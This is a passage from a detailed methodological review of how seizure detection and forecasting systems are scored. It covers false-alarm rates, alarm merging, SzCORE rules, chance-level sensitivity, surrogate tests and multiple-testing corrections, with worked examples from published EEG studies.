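The AUC of 0.854 is exactly the average of the sensitivity and the specificity, as are the study's other AUCs, apart from rounding. That average is the area under a ROC curve drawn through a single point, so Wang and colleagues evidently calculated the AUC from yes-or-no labels instead of graded scores. The usual AUC, based on every threshold, would probably be somewhat higher.

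The alarm rule reduces 79 false flags an hour to 0.12 false alarms an hour. The system raises an alarm when at least 16 of the last 20 segments are positive, then waits at least 65 minutes before it can raise another. If each segment between seizures had an independent 8.8% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least 16 positives in 20 segments would be less than one in a trillion. Before a seizure, when 79.6% of segments are flagged, it would be about 60%. The rule therefore removes nearly all scattered errors, and the remaining false alarms come from long runs of false flags.

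This can work well, as it did for one patient in another of their tests, with 24 inter-event hours and a 90-minute warning period. The specificity was 92.5%, which means about 1,620 false segments in the 24 hours. Those segments were never close enough together to set off an alarm, and the system predicted all seven of the patient's seizures.

The event-level results are probably too optimistic, however. Wang and colleagues chose the 16-of-20 rule after comparing it with 12 of 16 and 20 of 24 on the same seizures. They also picked the best of three ways of combining the electrodes for each patient after seeing the results. Extending the inter-event recordings from 24 to 48 hours per patient raised the false-alarm rate for the 60-minute warning period from 0.07 to 0.12 an hour and lowered the event sensitivity from 98.0% to 93.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer recordings include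 more varied brain states. If so, even 48 hours may not be enough.

Some studies mix the two kinds of result. Ji and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 88.09% and say that their model caught 56 of 64 seizures. But they give a sensitivity of 36.52% for a patient with three seizures, and the share of three seizures caught can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The percentages look like window sensitivities. Since 88.09% of 64 is 56.4, the count of 56 seems to come from multiplying the average by 64, and it may not match the number of seizures that set off an alarm.

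### The argument for merging flags

Chen and colleagues argue that counting each false window exaggerates the burden on the patient. A brief artefact can produce dozens of false windows in a row, but an implanted stimulator would treat them as a single episode. They therefore start an alarm when the smoothed score has been above the threshold for 30 seconds and end it when the score has been below the threshold for 60 seconds. This reduced their model's 112.4 false windows an hour to 0.32 false alarms an hour. They recommend reporting both the AUC for windows and the false-alarm rate for merged alarms.

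The argument is sound for a device that merges flags in the same way, but Chen and colleagues set no limit on how long an alarm can last. Their model flagged 23.5% of inter-event windows, or about 14 minutes in every hour. If the merged alarms included all of that time, then at 0.32 false alarms an hour, each would last about 44 minutes on average. A patient who stays out of the water until each alarm ends would lose a lot of time, even though the false alarm rate seems low.

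In extreme cases, merging alarms can give a useless system a good score. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns, describes a model that signals a seizure continuously. Its single alarm overlaps every real seizure, so its event sensitivity is perfect, and the alarm may count as only one false detection.

One solution is to report how long the false alarms last. *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors* does this for a system at two settings. At the first, the system detected about 89% of seizures and gave one false alarm an hour, lasting 2.7 minutes on average. At the second, it detected about 100% and gave four false alarms an hour, lasting 3.2 minutes on average. False alarms therefore took up about 3 minutes per hour at the first setting and 13 at the second.

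The same paper separates changes to the system from changes to the scoring. Its system extends each detection by a margin, called a collar, before scoring. A wider collar reduces false detections but also changes the other measures, so readers can see the tradeoff. By contrast, when Vandecasteele, De Cooman and colleagues (2017) score their system in *Automated Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Wearable ECG and PPG*, they count false alarms within a minute of each other as one. If the device doesn't merge them too, the wearer hears more false alarms than the published rate implies.

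### Which hours to divide by

The false-alarm rate depends on which hours are counted. In the invented trace, the second set of rules gave false alarms at 0:30, 1:20 and 3:30. Over all six hours, the rate is 0.5 an hour. If the researcher leaves out an hour on each side of the seizure, as Zheng and colleagues do, the same three alarms fall in four hours and the rate is 0.75. If the researcher leaves out four hours on each side, only the first hour of the recording remains, with one false alarm, so the rate is 1.0.

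The rate is higher still if the researcher drops the buffer hours but keeps the alarms that occurred in them, since three alarms divided by one hour gives a rate of 3.0. Chen and colleagues' definitions seem to allow this. They count an alarm as false if it doesn't overlap the half hour before any seizure, but they divide by only the hours that are at least four hours from a seizure. Their rate of 0.32 would be too high if they counted alarms inside the buffers, and otherwise it doesn't cover those hours.

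In the invented trace, longer buffers raised the rate because the false alarms happened to be early. If a model tends to raise its alarms too early, a longer buffer will probably lower the rate by removing those alarms from the count. Zheng and colleagues chose the shorter buffer partly for this reason. An alarm at the start of a four-hour buffer could come four hours before the seizure, which is not much help to a patient planning the day, while at the start of their buffer it would come no more than an hour before.

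Dividing the number of false alarms by all hours shows how many a wearer can expect per day. Seizure detection studies often do this, as *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* and *RobustSeiz* (2026) do. Dividing by inter-event hours shows how the system behaves when no event is near, which makes it easier to compare patients with different seizure frequencies. For someone with three seizures a month, four-hour buffers would remove only about 3% of the hours. The choice matters much more for hospital recordings, where several seizures may occur in a few days.

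### Time already under warning

A silent period also reduces the time in which a false alarm is possible. Wang and colleagues' silent period kept alarms at least 65 minutes apart, so the false alarm rate could not exceed 0.92 an hour even if the model flagged every segment. They set the silent period equal to the lead time plus the warning period, so a longer warning period means fewer opportunities for false alarms.

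One of their patients illustrates the effect. When the warning period rose from 30 to 90 minutes, specificity fell from 75.2% to 71.9%, so the model made more mistakes. But the false-alarm rate fell from 0.42 to 0.25 an hour, or from ten alarms to six in 24 hours. The ten alarms blocked new ones for 35 minutes each, or 5.8 hours, and the six blocked them for 95 minutes each, or 9.5 hours. Dividing the number of false alarms by the remaining hours, when the system could raise an alarm, gives rates of 0.55 and 0.41 an hour, an improvement of 25% instead of 40%.

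A rate per hour of wear is easier for the wearer to understand. The rate per free hour is more useful for comparing systems with different silent periods, because a developer can't lower it just by lengthening the silent period.

Forecasting systems can avoid the problem by issuing forecasts on a fixed schedule. *SeFEF* (Carmo, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes software for evaluating such systems. In its hourly example, the software averages one-minute scores in groups of five, takes the highest average in each hour and issues it as the forecast for the next hour. Every hour has exactly one forecast, so there are no repeated alarms to merge and no silent periods to subtract. However, the system responds more slowly, because a change in the signal at five past two can't affect the forecast until three o'clock.

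### Repeated alarms and clusters of seizures

The formula for event sensitivity given earlier counts seizures, so three early enough alarms before one seizure count as one seizure warned of. Chen and colleagues' formula instead divides the number of correct alarms by the number of correct alarms plus missed seizures. If there are three correct alarms before one seizure and none before a second, their formula gives 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, although the system caught half of the seizures. Their main table also lists the false-alarm rate of 0.32 next to a sensitivity of 74.3% that appears to be for windows, so the table doesn't show what share of seizures the alarms caught.

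Seizures often come in clusters, and researchers disagree about whether to count the later ones. Zheng and colleagues treated seizures less than an hour apart as one, which left 88 in their data. Wang and colleagues required at least two hours between seizures. Suppose a patient has three seizures 20 minutes apart and the device sounds one alarm ten minutes before the first. With a minimum lead time of 5 minutes and a warning period of 30, the alarm covers the first two seizures, which come 10 and 30 minutes after it, but not the third, which comes 50 minutes after it. The event sensitivity is 100% if the cluster counts as one event and 67% if each seizure counts separately. If seizures count separately and each alarm can match only one, the sensitivity is 33%.

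Counting every seizure can also make a system look better than it is. A rule that sounds an alarm after each seizure would catch many of the later seizures in clusters without detecting any sign that they were coming. These alarms add little, because the patient already knows that a seizure has just happened. But the later seizures can still hurt someone, so a system that ignored them would leave out part of the danger. Reporting results separately for first and later seizures would show how well a system does on each.

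### Averaging over patients or pooling

When a study has several patients, researchers can calculate a result for each patient and average the results, or they can add up all the events and hours and calculate one result from the totals. Vandecasteele and colleagues report both for a wearable heart monitor that detects seizures from a rise in heart rate. They tested it on 11 patients who had 47 seizures in 701 hours of recording.

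| | Average of patients | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 64% | 70% |
| False alarms per hour | 2.35 | 2.11 |

The pooled sensitivity is higher partly because the monitor detected nine of one patient's ten seizures, and that patient contributes 21% of the pooled seizures but only about 9% of the weight in the average. The average false-alarm rate is higher partly because the two patients with about four false alarms an hour had short recordings, which make up 6% of the hours but get 18% of the weight in the average.

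The average is closer to what a randomly chosen patient can expect, and the pooled figure is closer to the share of all seizures that the system catches. The average is also less stable when patients have few events, because a patient with a single seizure has a sensitivity of either 0 or 100%. For a patient with no seizures, sensitivity is undefined. *From Prediction to Practice* includes patients without events in its false-alarm rate but not in its sensitivity, so the false-alarm rate uses all the monitoring time.

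It isn't always clear which method a study used. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) reports that its system caught 97 of 141 seizures, "achieving 72.8% sensitivity". But 97 of 141 is 68.8%, so the higher figure is probably an average over the 24 patients. The two methods sometimes give nearly the same result. Zheng and colleagues' average sensitivity was 76.4%, and their pooled sensitivity was 76.1%.

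### The SzCORE rules

*SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common set of rules for scoring seizure detection algorithms, developed with doctors, engineers and people with epilepsy. The free software published with it applies these rules by comparing the list of seizures that a human expert marked with the list that the algorithm detected.

The scoring method first merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits any event longer than five minutes, because seizures rarely last longer than that. It then extends each marked seizure to include the 30 seconds before its start and the 60 seconds after its end. A seizure counts as detected if any detection overlaps this extended period, however briefly. A detection that doesn't overlap any extended period is a false alarm.

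The five-minute limit mostly prevents an algorithm from scoring well by raising one endless alarm. An algorithm that signalled a seizure for a whole day would produce 288 five-minute detections, and if the only real seizure lasted a minute, at least 286 of them would be false. The limit also prevents merging from reducing a long run of false detections to one. If an algorithm raised a ten-second false detection every minute for an hour, the software would merge all 60 and then split the result into 12.

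*EEGAgentBench* (2026), which uses SzCORE-style scoring, explains that one detection can match several seizures and that several detections around the same seizure add no false alarms. Two seizures therefore both count as detected if one detection overlaps them, and repeated alarms before one event count once.

Dan and colleagues ask researchers to report sensitivity, precision (PPV), false alarms per day and the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. They want each measure calculated for both events and one-second samples, for each patient, and then averaged across patients. They leave out specificity and accuracy because separate "non-seizure" events can't be counted, and because both measures are very high for samples when seizures are so rare. The proposal also covers file formats and how to divide the data.

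Before these rules, the same detection could count as correct in one study and false in another. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection*, from 2026, still allows no tolerance, so a detection that ends 20 seconds before the marked start of a seizure is false there but correct under SzCORE. A detection that ends 90 seconds before the start is false under SzCORE but correct in *Intra- and Inter-Subject Perspectives on the Detection of Focal Onset Motor Seizures*, which allows two minutes on either side.

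de Rooij and Hunyadi (2025), in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection*, used SzCORE to test whether a general model improves when they adapt it to a patient. They adjusted the thresholds until the models had about the same event sensitivity, 63%, and then compared the false alarms. The general model raised 12.0 a day and the adapted one 5.2. Without matching the sensitivities first, they couldn't have told whether the adapted model was better or just more cautious.

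The detection contest with more than 4,300 hours of hospital EEG also used these rules. According to *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, the winning model had a sensitivity of 37%, a precision of 29% and 1.34 false alarms a day. Among the top five, sensitivity ranged from 30% to 58%, and false alarms from 1.34 to 14 a day. *RobustSeiz* uses the same software but pools its counts instead of averaging over patients, so it warns that its results are not directly comparable with the contest's.

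The tolerance after a seizure is generous for a device meant to call for help. If a seizure lasts two minutes, a detection that starts almost three minutes after the seizure began still counts. *RobustSeiz* points out that doctors treat a convulsive seizure lasting five minutes as an emergency, so a late alarm leaves less time for treatment even though it counts as a success. The paper therefore also reports the delay.

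SzCORE can't score a predictor without changes. Its rules would count an alarm ten minutes before a seizure as a false alarm and the seizure as missed. A version for prediction would have to specify a minimum lead time, a warning period and a way of handling silent periods, and these depend much more than detection settings do on what the patient does after the alarm. Dan and colleagues call even their own settings "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and expect some users to adapt them.

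## Time in warning and comparison with chance

A seizure predictor that ignored the EEG and sounded an alarm every half hour would warn of every seizure if the warning period was also half an hour. If it sounded alarms at random, twice an hour on average, it would still warn of 63% of seizures. Sensitivity and a false-alarm rate therefore mean little without the sensitivity that a system with no information would reach by raising alarms equally often.

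### What random alarms would catch

Winterhalder and colleagues derived this figure. Suppose a system raises alarms at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and the warning period lasts T hours. For each seizure, there is a stretch of T hours in which an alarm would have been correct. Cut that stretch into short slices of length I. Each slice has a probability λI of containing an alarm, so the probability that all T/I slices are empty is (1 − λI)^(T/I). As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), which leaves

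chance sensitivity = 1 − exp(−λT)

With one alarm an hour and a half-hour warning period, five-minute slices give 41% and the formula gives 39%.

Random alarms sometimes fall close together, so their warning periods overlap. Evenly spaced alarms at the same rate cover more time, so their chance sensitivity is higher. It equals λT, up to a maximum of 100%.

| False alarms per hour | Warning period | Chance sensitivity, random alarms | Chance sensitivity, evenly spaced alarms |
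|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30 minutes | 7% | 7.5% |
| 0.15 | 2 hours | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 50 minutes | 57% | 83% |
| 1.251 | 30 minutes | 47% | 63% |

The last row uses the alarm rate from *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, the September 2026 study whose system caught 97 of 141 seizures in the Boston children's recordings. The random formula predicts that alarms at that rate would catch about 47% of seizures without using the EEG. At 0.15 alarms an hour, chance would account for only about ten of the 141 seizures, so catching 97 would be far better than chance.

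Dana and Ahmed, who ran the study, compared their result with chance by applying the random formula to each patient's false-alarm rate. They expected 60.4 seizures to be caught by chance. The probability of catching 97 or more by chance was 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 60 billion.

However, their system stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm, so its alarms cannot bunch as random ones do. With a 30-minute warning period, no alarm can fall within another's warning period, and the chance sensitivity is λT, as for evenly spaced alarms. Recalculating from their table of patients gives about 84 seizures by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. The 97 they observed is still higher, but the probability of reaching that number by chance is closer to one in 200, even if the seizures are independent of each other.

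One patient's results show how much the choice of formula matters. The system caught all 13 of this patient's seizures while raising 1.86 false alarms an hour. Random alarms at that rate would catch all 13 about once in 700 attempts, but 39% of the time if they were at least half an hour apart. The average AUC of the window scores was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing, which is another reason for caution. Dana and Ahmed reply that AUC measures how well single windows are ranked, whereas an alarm depends on several windows together.

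Chance also explains most of the difference between two of the system's settings. In 20 of the patients, the system caught 74.2% of seizures at 1.244 false alarms an hour. With thresholds chosen to keep the rate to at most one an hour, it caught 60.9% at 0.951 an hour. Subtracting λT to account for chance leaves 12 percentage points in the first case and 13 in the second, so the system lost about as much sensitivity as an uninformed one would have.

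### The seizure prediction characteristic

Winterhalder and colleagues measure sensitivity over a range of settings so that a method's score does not depend on one choice of false prediction rate and warning period. They fix a maximum false prediction rate, a minimum lead time and a warning period, lower the threshold until the false predictions reach the maximum, and record the sensitivity. They repeat this over a range of all three settings and plot the resulting function, the seizure prediction characteristic, alongside the curves for random and periodic alarms.

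At 0.15 false predictions an hour, the dynamical similarity index had a sensitivity of 10 to 20% with a warning period of a few minutes. Sensitivity rose faster than the chance curves as the warning period lengthened to 36 minutes, then levelled off at about 50%. Beyond 36 minutes, a longer warning period improved sensitivity no more than it would for random alarms.

Sensitivity also came close to 100% when Winterhalder and colleagues allowed one false prediction an hour, but they did not count this in the method's favor. The method was inactive for half an hour after each alarm, so at that rate they could test it on only half of the recording. This let them lower the threshold much further.

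The proposed maximum of 0.15 false alarms an hour is based on the average seizure rate, 3.6 a day, that an earlier study reported for patients under observation in hospital. At any higher rate, false alarms would outnumber seizures, and more than half of all alarms would be wrong even if the method predicted every seizure. But doctors reduce these patients' medication to provoke seizures, so the limit is lenient for a device that people would wear in ordinary life. For a patient at home with three seizures a month, 97% of alarms would be false at the same limit.

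Checking a stricter limit on false alarms takes a longer recording. A limit of one a day requires at least 24 hours of seizure-free recording, and a limit of three a month requires ten days. Researchers, including Feldwisch-Drentrup, Schelter and colleagues (2010) in *Joining the benefits*, kept using the hospital figure.

### False warning time

A patient who gets two false alarms a day may spend 20 minutes or four hours under false warnings, depending on how long each warning lasts. Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2007), in *Seizure prediction*, therefore proposed reporting the false warning time, the share of time a patient spends waiting for seizures that do not occur. With a two-hour warning period, two false alarms take up at most 4 of 24 hours, or 16.7% of a seizure-free day.

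The idea was tested on recordings from four patients, with 105 seizures and 699 hours of recording between seizures. The test used a measure of synchronization between the signals at two electrodes. For one patient, a lead time of 2 minutes and a warning period of 120 minutes gave a sensitivity of almost 80%. The false warning time was 15%, and half of the alarms were false. Halving the warning period halved the false warning time but lowered the sensitivity by 30%.

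Schelter and colleagues count only the warning period as waiting, not the lead time before it, which makes the total much smaller when the lead time is long. With a lead time of four hours and a warning period of two, two false alarms a day take up 16.7% of the time by their count and 50% if both periods count. They cite an estimate of 63% for an earlier study that used one undivided prediction period. Leaving out the lead time makes sense for a stimulator that switches on only when the lead time ends, but a patient who learns at noon that a seizure may come between four and six o'clock will probably not feel free in the hours before four.

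Whether such a burden is acceptable depends on how often the patient has seizures. Schelter and colleagues suggest that someone with frequent seizures and a sensitive device might accept four hours a day of needless waiting. Someone with a few seizures a month, some of which the device misses, might refuse it.

### Comparison at equal time in warning

Time in warning includes the correct warnings that false warning time leaves out, and it gives a simple standard for chance. If warnings are unrelated to seizures, a seizure is as likely to fall within a warning as any other moment, so a device that shows a warning 30% of the time will catch about 30% of seizures by chance.

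Snyder and colleagues turned this into a formal test in 2008, as part of NeuroVista's work on its implant. As DiLorenzo and colleagues explain, the measure is the system's sensitivity minus that of a chance predictor that is in warning for the same proportion of time. A light that is always red has a sensitivity of 100%, but so does the chance predictor, so the difference is zero.

A minimum lead time makes the calculation slightly more complicated, because a seizure that comes too soon after an alarm counts as missed even though the warning is on. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* gives the formulas. For a lead time L, a warning period T and a time in warning ρ, the chance predictor starts warnings at the rate

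λ = −ln(1 − ρ) / (L + T)

and its sensitivity is

chance sensitivity = 1 − exp[−λ(L + T) + 1 − exp(−λL)]

If the lead time L is zero, the chance predictor's sensitivity equals ρ, the proportion of time in warning. With a lead time of 5 minutes, a warning period of 30 minutes and 30% of time in warning, its sensitivity is 26%. A binomial calculation then gives the probability that the chance predictor would catch at least as many seizures as the real system.

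Systems with the same false-alarm rate can spend very different amounts of time in warning. Suppose two devices each give 2.4 false alarms a day. If each warning lasts ten minutes on the first device and three hours on the second, false warnings take up 1.7% of the day on the first and 30% on the second.

*Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* reports results for one method with different warning durations. Its averages appear to include only the patients whose seizures the method predicted better than chance.

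| | Persistence under 15 minutes | Persistence of 50 to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients above chance | 6 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| False alarms per hour | 0.59 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Time in warning | 30% | 35–37% |
| Sensitivity | 90.3% | 94.6% |
| Sensitivity minus time in warning | 60 points | 58–60 points |

The long warnings produce at most a fifth as many false alarms per hour as the short ones, but they take up slightly more of the patient's time, and their average margin over chance is about the same. Dividing time in warning by the number of warnings gives an average duration of a little over an hour at the long setting and under half an hour at the short one.

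NeuroVista switched on a patient's red light only if the software caught more than 65% of the seizures in that patient's recordings and did better than chance. The software met both criteria for 11 of 14 patients. The 65% rule matters because a system that catches 12% of seizures while spending 2% of the time in warning beats chance but is of little use.

*Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* compared its algorithm with a chance predictor that had the same total time in warning, warning duration and persistence rules. The algorithm did better than the chance predictor in all three dogs, which had 125 seizures in recordings averaging 326 days. Changing the threshold produces a curve of sensitivity against time in warning, and some researchers report the area under it.

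### Testing the chance models

The random formula assumes that alarms occur independently and at a steady average rate. Real predictors seldom behave like this, even when they have no ability to predict. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, tested how much this matters by building deliberately useless predictors. They simulated 100,000 patients, each with 15 seizures over about five days, and counted how often one did significantly better than the formula. At a significance level of 5%, this should happen in about 5% of patients.

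| Useless predictor | Patients in whom it "beat chance" |
|---|---|
| No alarms for 7 to 10 hours after each seizure | Almost 80% |
| Alarms not randomly spaced, no pause after seizures | 15.4% |
| Random alarms, one every 26 hours | 7.8% |
| Random alarms, seizures closer together | Up to 10.5% |

The first row imitates a real effect. A seizure changes the EEG for hours, which can keep a predictor from raising alarms. Suppose a patient has a seizure every 12 hours, and the predictor raises no alarms for 8 hours after each one, then raises them at random, averaging one an hour. With a one-hour warning period, about three false alarms fall in the 11 hours before that period, a rate of 0.27 an hour. The formula gives a chance sensitivity of 24%, but the predictor actually catches 63% of seizures because they all occur while it is averaging one alarm an hour.

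In the last two rows, the test still fails too often even though the predictor satisfies every assumption of the formula. One alarm every 26 hours gives fewer than five in the whole recording. In some patients, very few alarms happen to fall outside the warning periods, so the measured false-alarm rate and the chance sensitivity calculated from it are both too low.

Andrzejak and colleagues used these results to question published claims. In one 2003 study, a predictor beat the random formula even though its readings did not differ significantly between pre-seizure and other EEG. The study's researchers concluded that the EEG before a seizure carried some information. But they had switched the predictor off for a while after each alarm, which breaks the assumption that alarms are independent, and they had tuned its settings on the test data.

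### Surrogate seizure times and alarm times

In 2003, Andrzejak and others introduced another way to measure chance performance, using surrogate seizure times. They kept the alarms where they were, shuffled the intervals between seizures to produce a new sequence of seizure times, and scored the alarms against it. After many shuffles, they could compare the real result with the range of chance results.

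With surrogates, silent periods, matching rules and unusual definitions of a false alarm affect the real and scrambled results alike, so researchers don't need a formula for each variation. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* generates random seizure times 100 times per patient, keeping the number of seizures and the distribution of intervals, and recalculates the AUC each time. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* moves each seizure separately to a random point in the seizure-free stretch.

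Surrogate seizure times also have weaknesses, which Andrzejak and colleagues described in 2009. If a recording has only three intervals between seizures, they can be arranged in just six orders, too few for a test at the 5% level. The method also assumes that seizures don't affect the alarms, so it can't account for a predictor that stops raising alarms after each seizure.

They therefore proposed surrogate alarm times, in which the seizures stay in place and a computer draws new alarms at random from the observed intervals between alarms. If the predictor is slow to raise its first alarm after a seizure, the computer draws the first intervals separately so that the surrogates are slow as well. With 19 surrogates, a useless predictor has about a one in 20 chance of beating them all. In the simulations with the long pause after seizures, surrogates with separately drawn first intervals reduced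 the share of false successes from almost 80% to 4.0%.

The surrogate test still detected real skill in roughly 80% of simulated patients when informed alarms made up about a quarter of the total. However, researchers can build the pause after seizures into the surrogates only if they have noticed it. Beating one set of surrogates rules out only the explanation those surrogates represent, and Andrzejak and colleagues acknowledge that another uninformed process might still account for the result.

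### Clusters and daily rhythms

Sounding an alarm after each seizure can beat chance by a wide margin when seizures come in clusters. Suppose a patient has five clusters in 30 days, each with four seizures an hour apart, and a device shows a warning for three hours after every seizure. It catches 15 of the 20 seizures with only 4% of time in warning. It catches none if only the first seizure of each cluster counts.

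*Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) describes the same trick with aftershocks. Its naive predictor declares a 21-day alarm around each earthquake above a chosen magnitude. When the researchers kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the times of the earthquakes in a real catalogue, the predictor appeared to do far better than chance, because shuffling broke up the clusters of earthquakes. They present this as a flaw in the test and do not claim that the predictor has any skill.

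Surrogate seizure times share this flaw. Even if the shuffle preserves the short intervals within clusters, the alarms follow the original seizures instead of the shuffled ones. A researcher can avoid the problem by rerunning the whole rule on each shuffled sequence, or by scoring the first seizure of each cluster separately.

Time of day can be a real predictor when seizures follow a daily rhythm. Suppose 80% of a patient's seizures occur between six in the morning and two in the afternoon. A clock that shows a warning during those eight hours catches 80% of seizures with 33% of time in warning. That may help the patient, but it doesn't justify implanting electrodes. An EEG predictor should catch more seizures than the clock with the same time in warning. This comparison can be made with surrogates in which seizures are shifted only by whole days, so each one stays at its original hour.

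Some forecasts also use longer cycles, which can appear in random data. In March 2026 Andrzejak and colleagues published a further study with synthetic seizures. According to a summary by the medical-education site Omnicuris, random sequences of seizures often showed cycles that were highly significant in standard tests. Random forecasts of random seizures could reach a sensitivity of 79% with 42% of time in warning. Surrogate tests showed that chance could explain this result, even though it looks far better than that of the usual chance predictor.

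Researchers can also find cycles by using data recorded after the moment of the forecast. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) found that forecasts using only past data did substantially worse than forecasts made this way, which suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated how accurate such forecasts are.

### Many channels, settings and patients

A 5% significance level applies to one test. A researcher who tries 20 independent useless predictors has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Seizure researchers often try many pairs of electrodes, thresholds and warning periods for each patient and then report the best combination.

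*Focal onset seizure prediction using convolutional networks* (2018) sets out a correction that Schelter and colleagues also used. Let P be the probability of catching one seizure by chance and K the number of seizures. The probability of catching at least k of them is

1 − Σ C(K, j) Pʲ (1 − P)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j seizures from K. If the researcher picks the best of d independent features, the sum is raised to the power d before subtracting it from 1.

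If a patient has five seizures and a system with a half-hour warning period raises 0.15 false alarms an hour, P is 7.5%. The probability of catching two or more seizures by chance is 4.8%, so two are just enough for significance at the 5% level. If the researcher picks the best of 15 independent features, that probability rises to 52%. The probability of catching three or more is then 5.5%, so the result is significant only if the system catches at least four of the five.

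Schelter and colleagues had 15 electrode pairs per patient and didn't know how closely the pairs were related, so they calculated one limit as if all 15 were equivalent and another as if all were independent. They also tried 72 combinations of lead time and warning period, of which about 5% should pass by chance, and counted how many passed.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
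| Settings that passed, pairs equivalent | 42% | 46% | 35% | 40% |
| Settings that passed, pairs independent | 13% | 6% | 7% | 4% |

They conclude that the method beat chance in three of the four patients. Under the stricter limit, the evidence for two of these is weak, because only 6% and 7% of the 72 settings passed, or about four and five, and chance alone would produce between three and four. Neighbouring settings also tend to pass or fail together, so a small excess is even weaker evidence than it would be with 72 independent tests.

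Feldwisch-Drentrup and colleagues adjusted their random predictor for the settings they had tuned, and they required a prediction method to beat it in at least three of the eight patients. By luck alone, a method would pass a test at the 5% level in at least two of eight patients 5.7% of the time, but in at least three only 0.6% of the time. Two methods used separately each passed in two patients. When an alarm required both methods to respond within 30 minutes, the combination passed in four patients, and average sensitivity rose from about 25% to 43%.

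A stricter approach requires each patient's result to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* reports p-values from 0.008 to 0.078 for 13 patients and counts the ten below 0.05 as successes. The Bonferroni limit for 13 tests is 0.0038, and none of the p-values is that low. As a group, though, the ten successes are very strong evidence of better-than-chance prediction, because chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

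That conclusion depends on the p-values being correct, and the same table gives reason to doubt them. It lists a sensitivity of 78% for two patients who had three seizures each, which is impossible if sensitivity is the share of seizures caught.

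## Running the test on continuous recordings

A team in California and Pennsylvania ran six existing seizure models over continuous recordings, and the models typically did no better than chance. Results also depend heavily on the details of the test. On CHB-MIT, the public set of recordings from children in Boston, published false-alarm rates range from one every four days to more than one an hour.

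### What a continuous test includes

The recording should have no gaps beyond those the device itself would have. It should include sleep, chewing, loose electrodes and the disturbed EEG after each seizure, because a patient's device has to score all of them.

The training data must come before the test data. Carmo and colleagues' software keeps this order with time series cross-validation. The researcher typically fits the model to the first part of the recording and tests it on the next part, then adds that part to the training data and tests on the part after that.

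The threshold also has to come from earlier data. Carmo and colleagues fit two bell curves to the training scores, one for low scores and one for high, and put the threshold where the curves cross. Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*, instead tuned a seizure detector's threshold on each test patient and got values from 0.4 to 0.9, so someone fitting the detector to a new patient would not know which value to use.

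A threshold that worked on one set of patients may not work on another. In *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, the settings gave 93% sensitivity with 0.95 false alarms an hour on the data used to choose them, but 72.8% sensitivity with 1.25 false alarms an hour on new patients. The results on the tuning data were probably too good, because most of those patients had also contributed to the training data.

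Preprocessing can also let later data affect the model's input. Kartali and colleagues rescaled each channel by its average and spread over the whole recording session, which could last four hours, so the scaling of the first minute could depend on data recorded hours later. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their alarm score by averaging only the previous 60 seconds. They exclude the first minute of each recording because it doesn't yet have 60 seconds of data before it.

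Finally, the researcher has to account for every hour and every event. When NeuroVista tested its implant in six dogs, radio interruptions spoiled 3.8% of the 11,671 hours, according to DiLorenzo and colleagues, so the system could not have given a warning during about 440 of them. The Boston recordings contain 198 seizures, but the 72.8% above covers only 141. The patients still had the other 57, many of which may have been left out because they closely followed another seizure or came soon after the start of a file, leaving no full pre-event period to score.

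### Replays and live tests

A pseudo-prospective test replays an existing recording to the software in chronological order, with the model and threshold fixed beforehand. In a prospective test, the system runs on a patient while the outcome is still unknown.

A model can keep learning during a replay if it learns only from data already replayed. Yang, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting*, used a seizure detector to label incoming EEG and retrained each patient's predictor on those labels. They used the experts' labels only to score the predictions. Across ten patients and 59 recording sessions, retraining raised sensitivity by 14.3% and cut false alarms by 19.6%, both in relative terms. In a test like this, the researcher has to fix the rule for updating the model in advance, but the model itself can change.

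Chen and colleagues' alarm score would work in real time, but they call their test retrospective and say that its false-alarm rate is not a clinical one. *CLSP-REQA* (2026), which also describes a seizure predictor tested on hospital recordings, says that even a strict retrospective test does not give a clinical false-alarm rate. Hospital recordings do not capture the effects of ageing electrodes or the more varied artefacts of daily life.

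Another weakness of a replay is that a researcher can easily repeat it with a new threshold if the first disappoints, and readers may see only the last run. A live trial gives one attempt, but the patient's reaction can complicate the scoring. Someone who takes a fast-acting drug when the warning comes on may prevent the seizure, and the correct warning then looks like a false alarm.

### Six seizure models on five patients

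*Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting* (Acharya, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) replayed hospital recordings from five patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. Each patient had 6 to 14 days of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, with 10 to 13 lead seizures (here, seizures at least eight hours after the previous one).

The six models were a nearest-neighbour classifier, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a convolutional neural network and a transformer. The first two followed influential papers on forecasting, and the support vector machine and random forest had done well in the Kaggle contests. Each model learned from the hour ending five minutes before a seizure and from hours at least three hours from any seizure.

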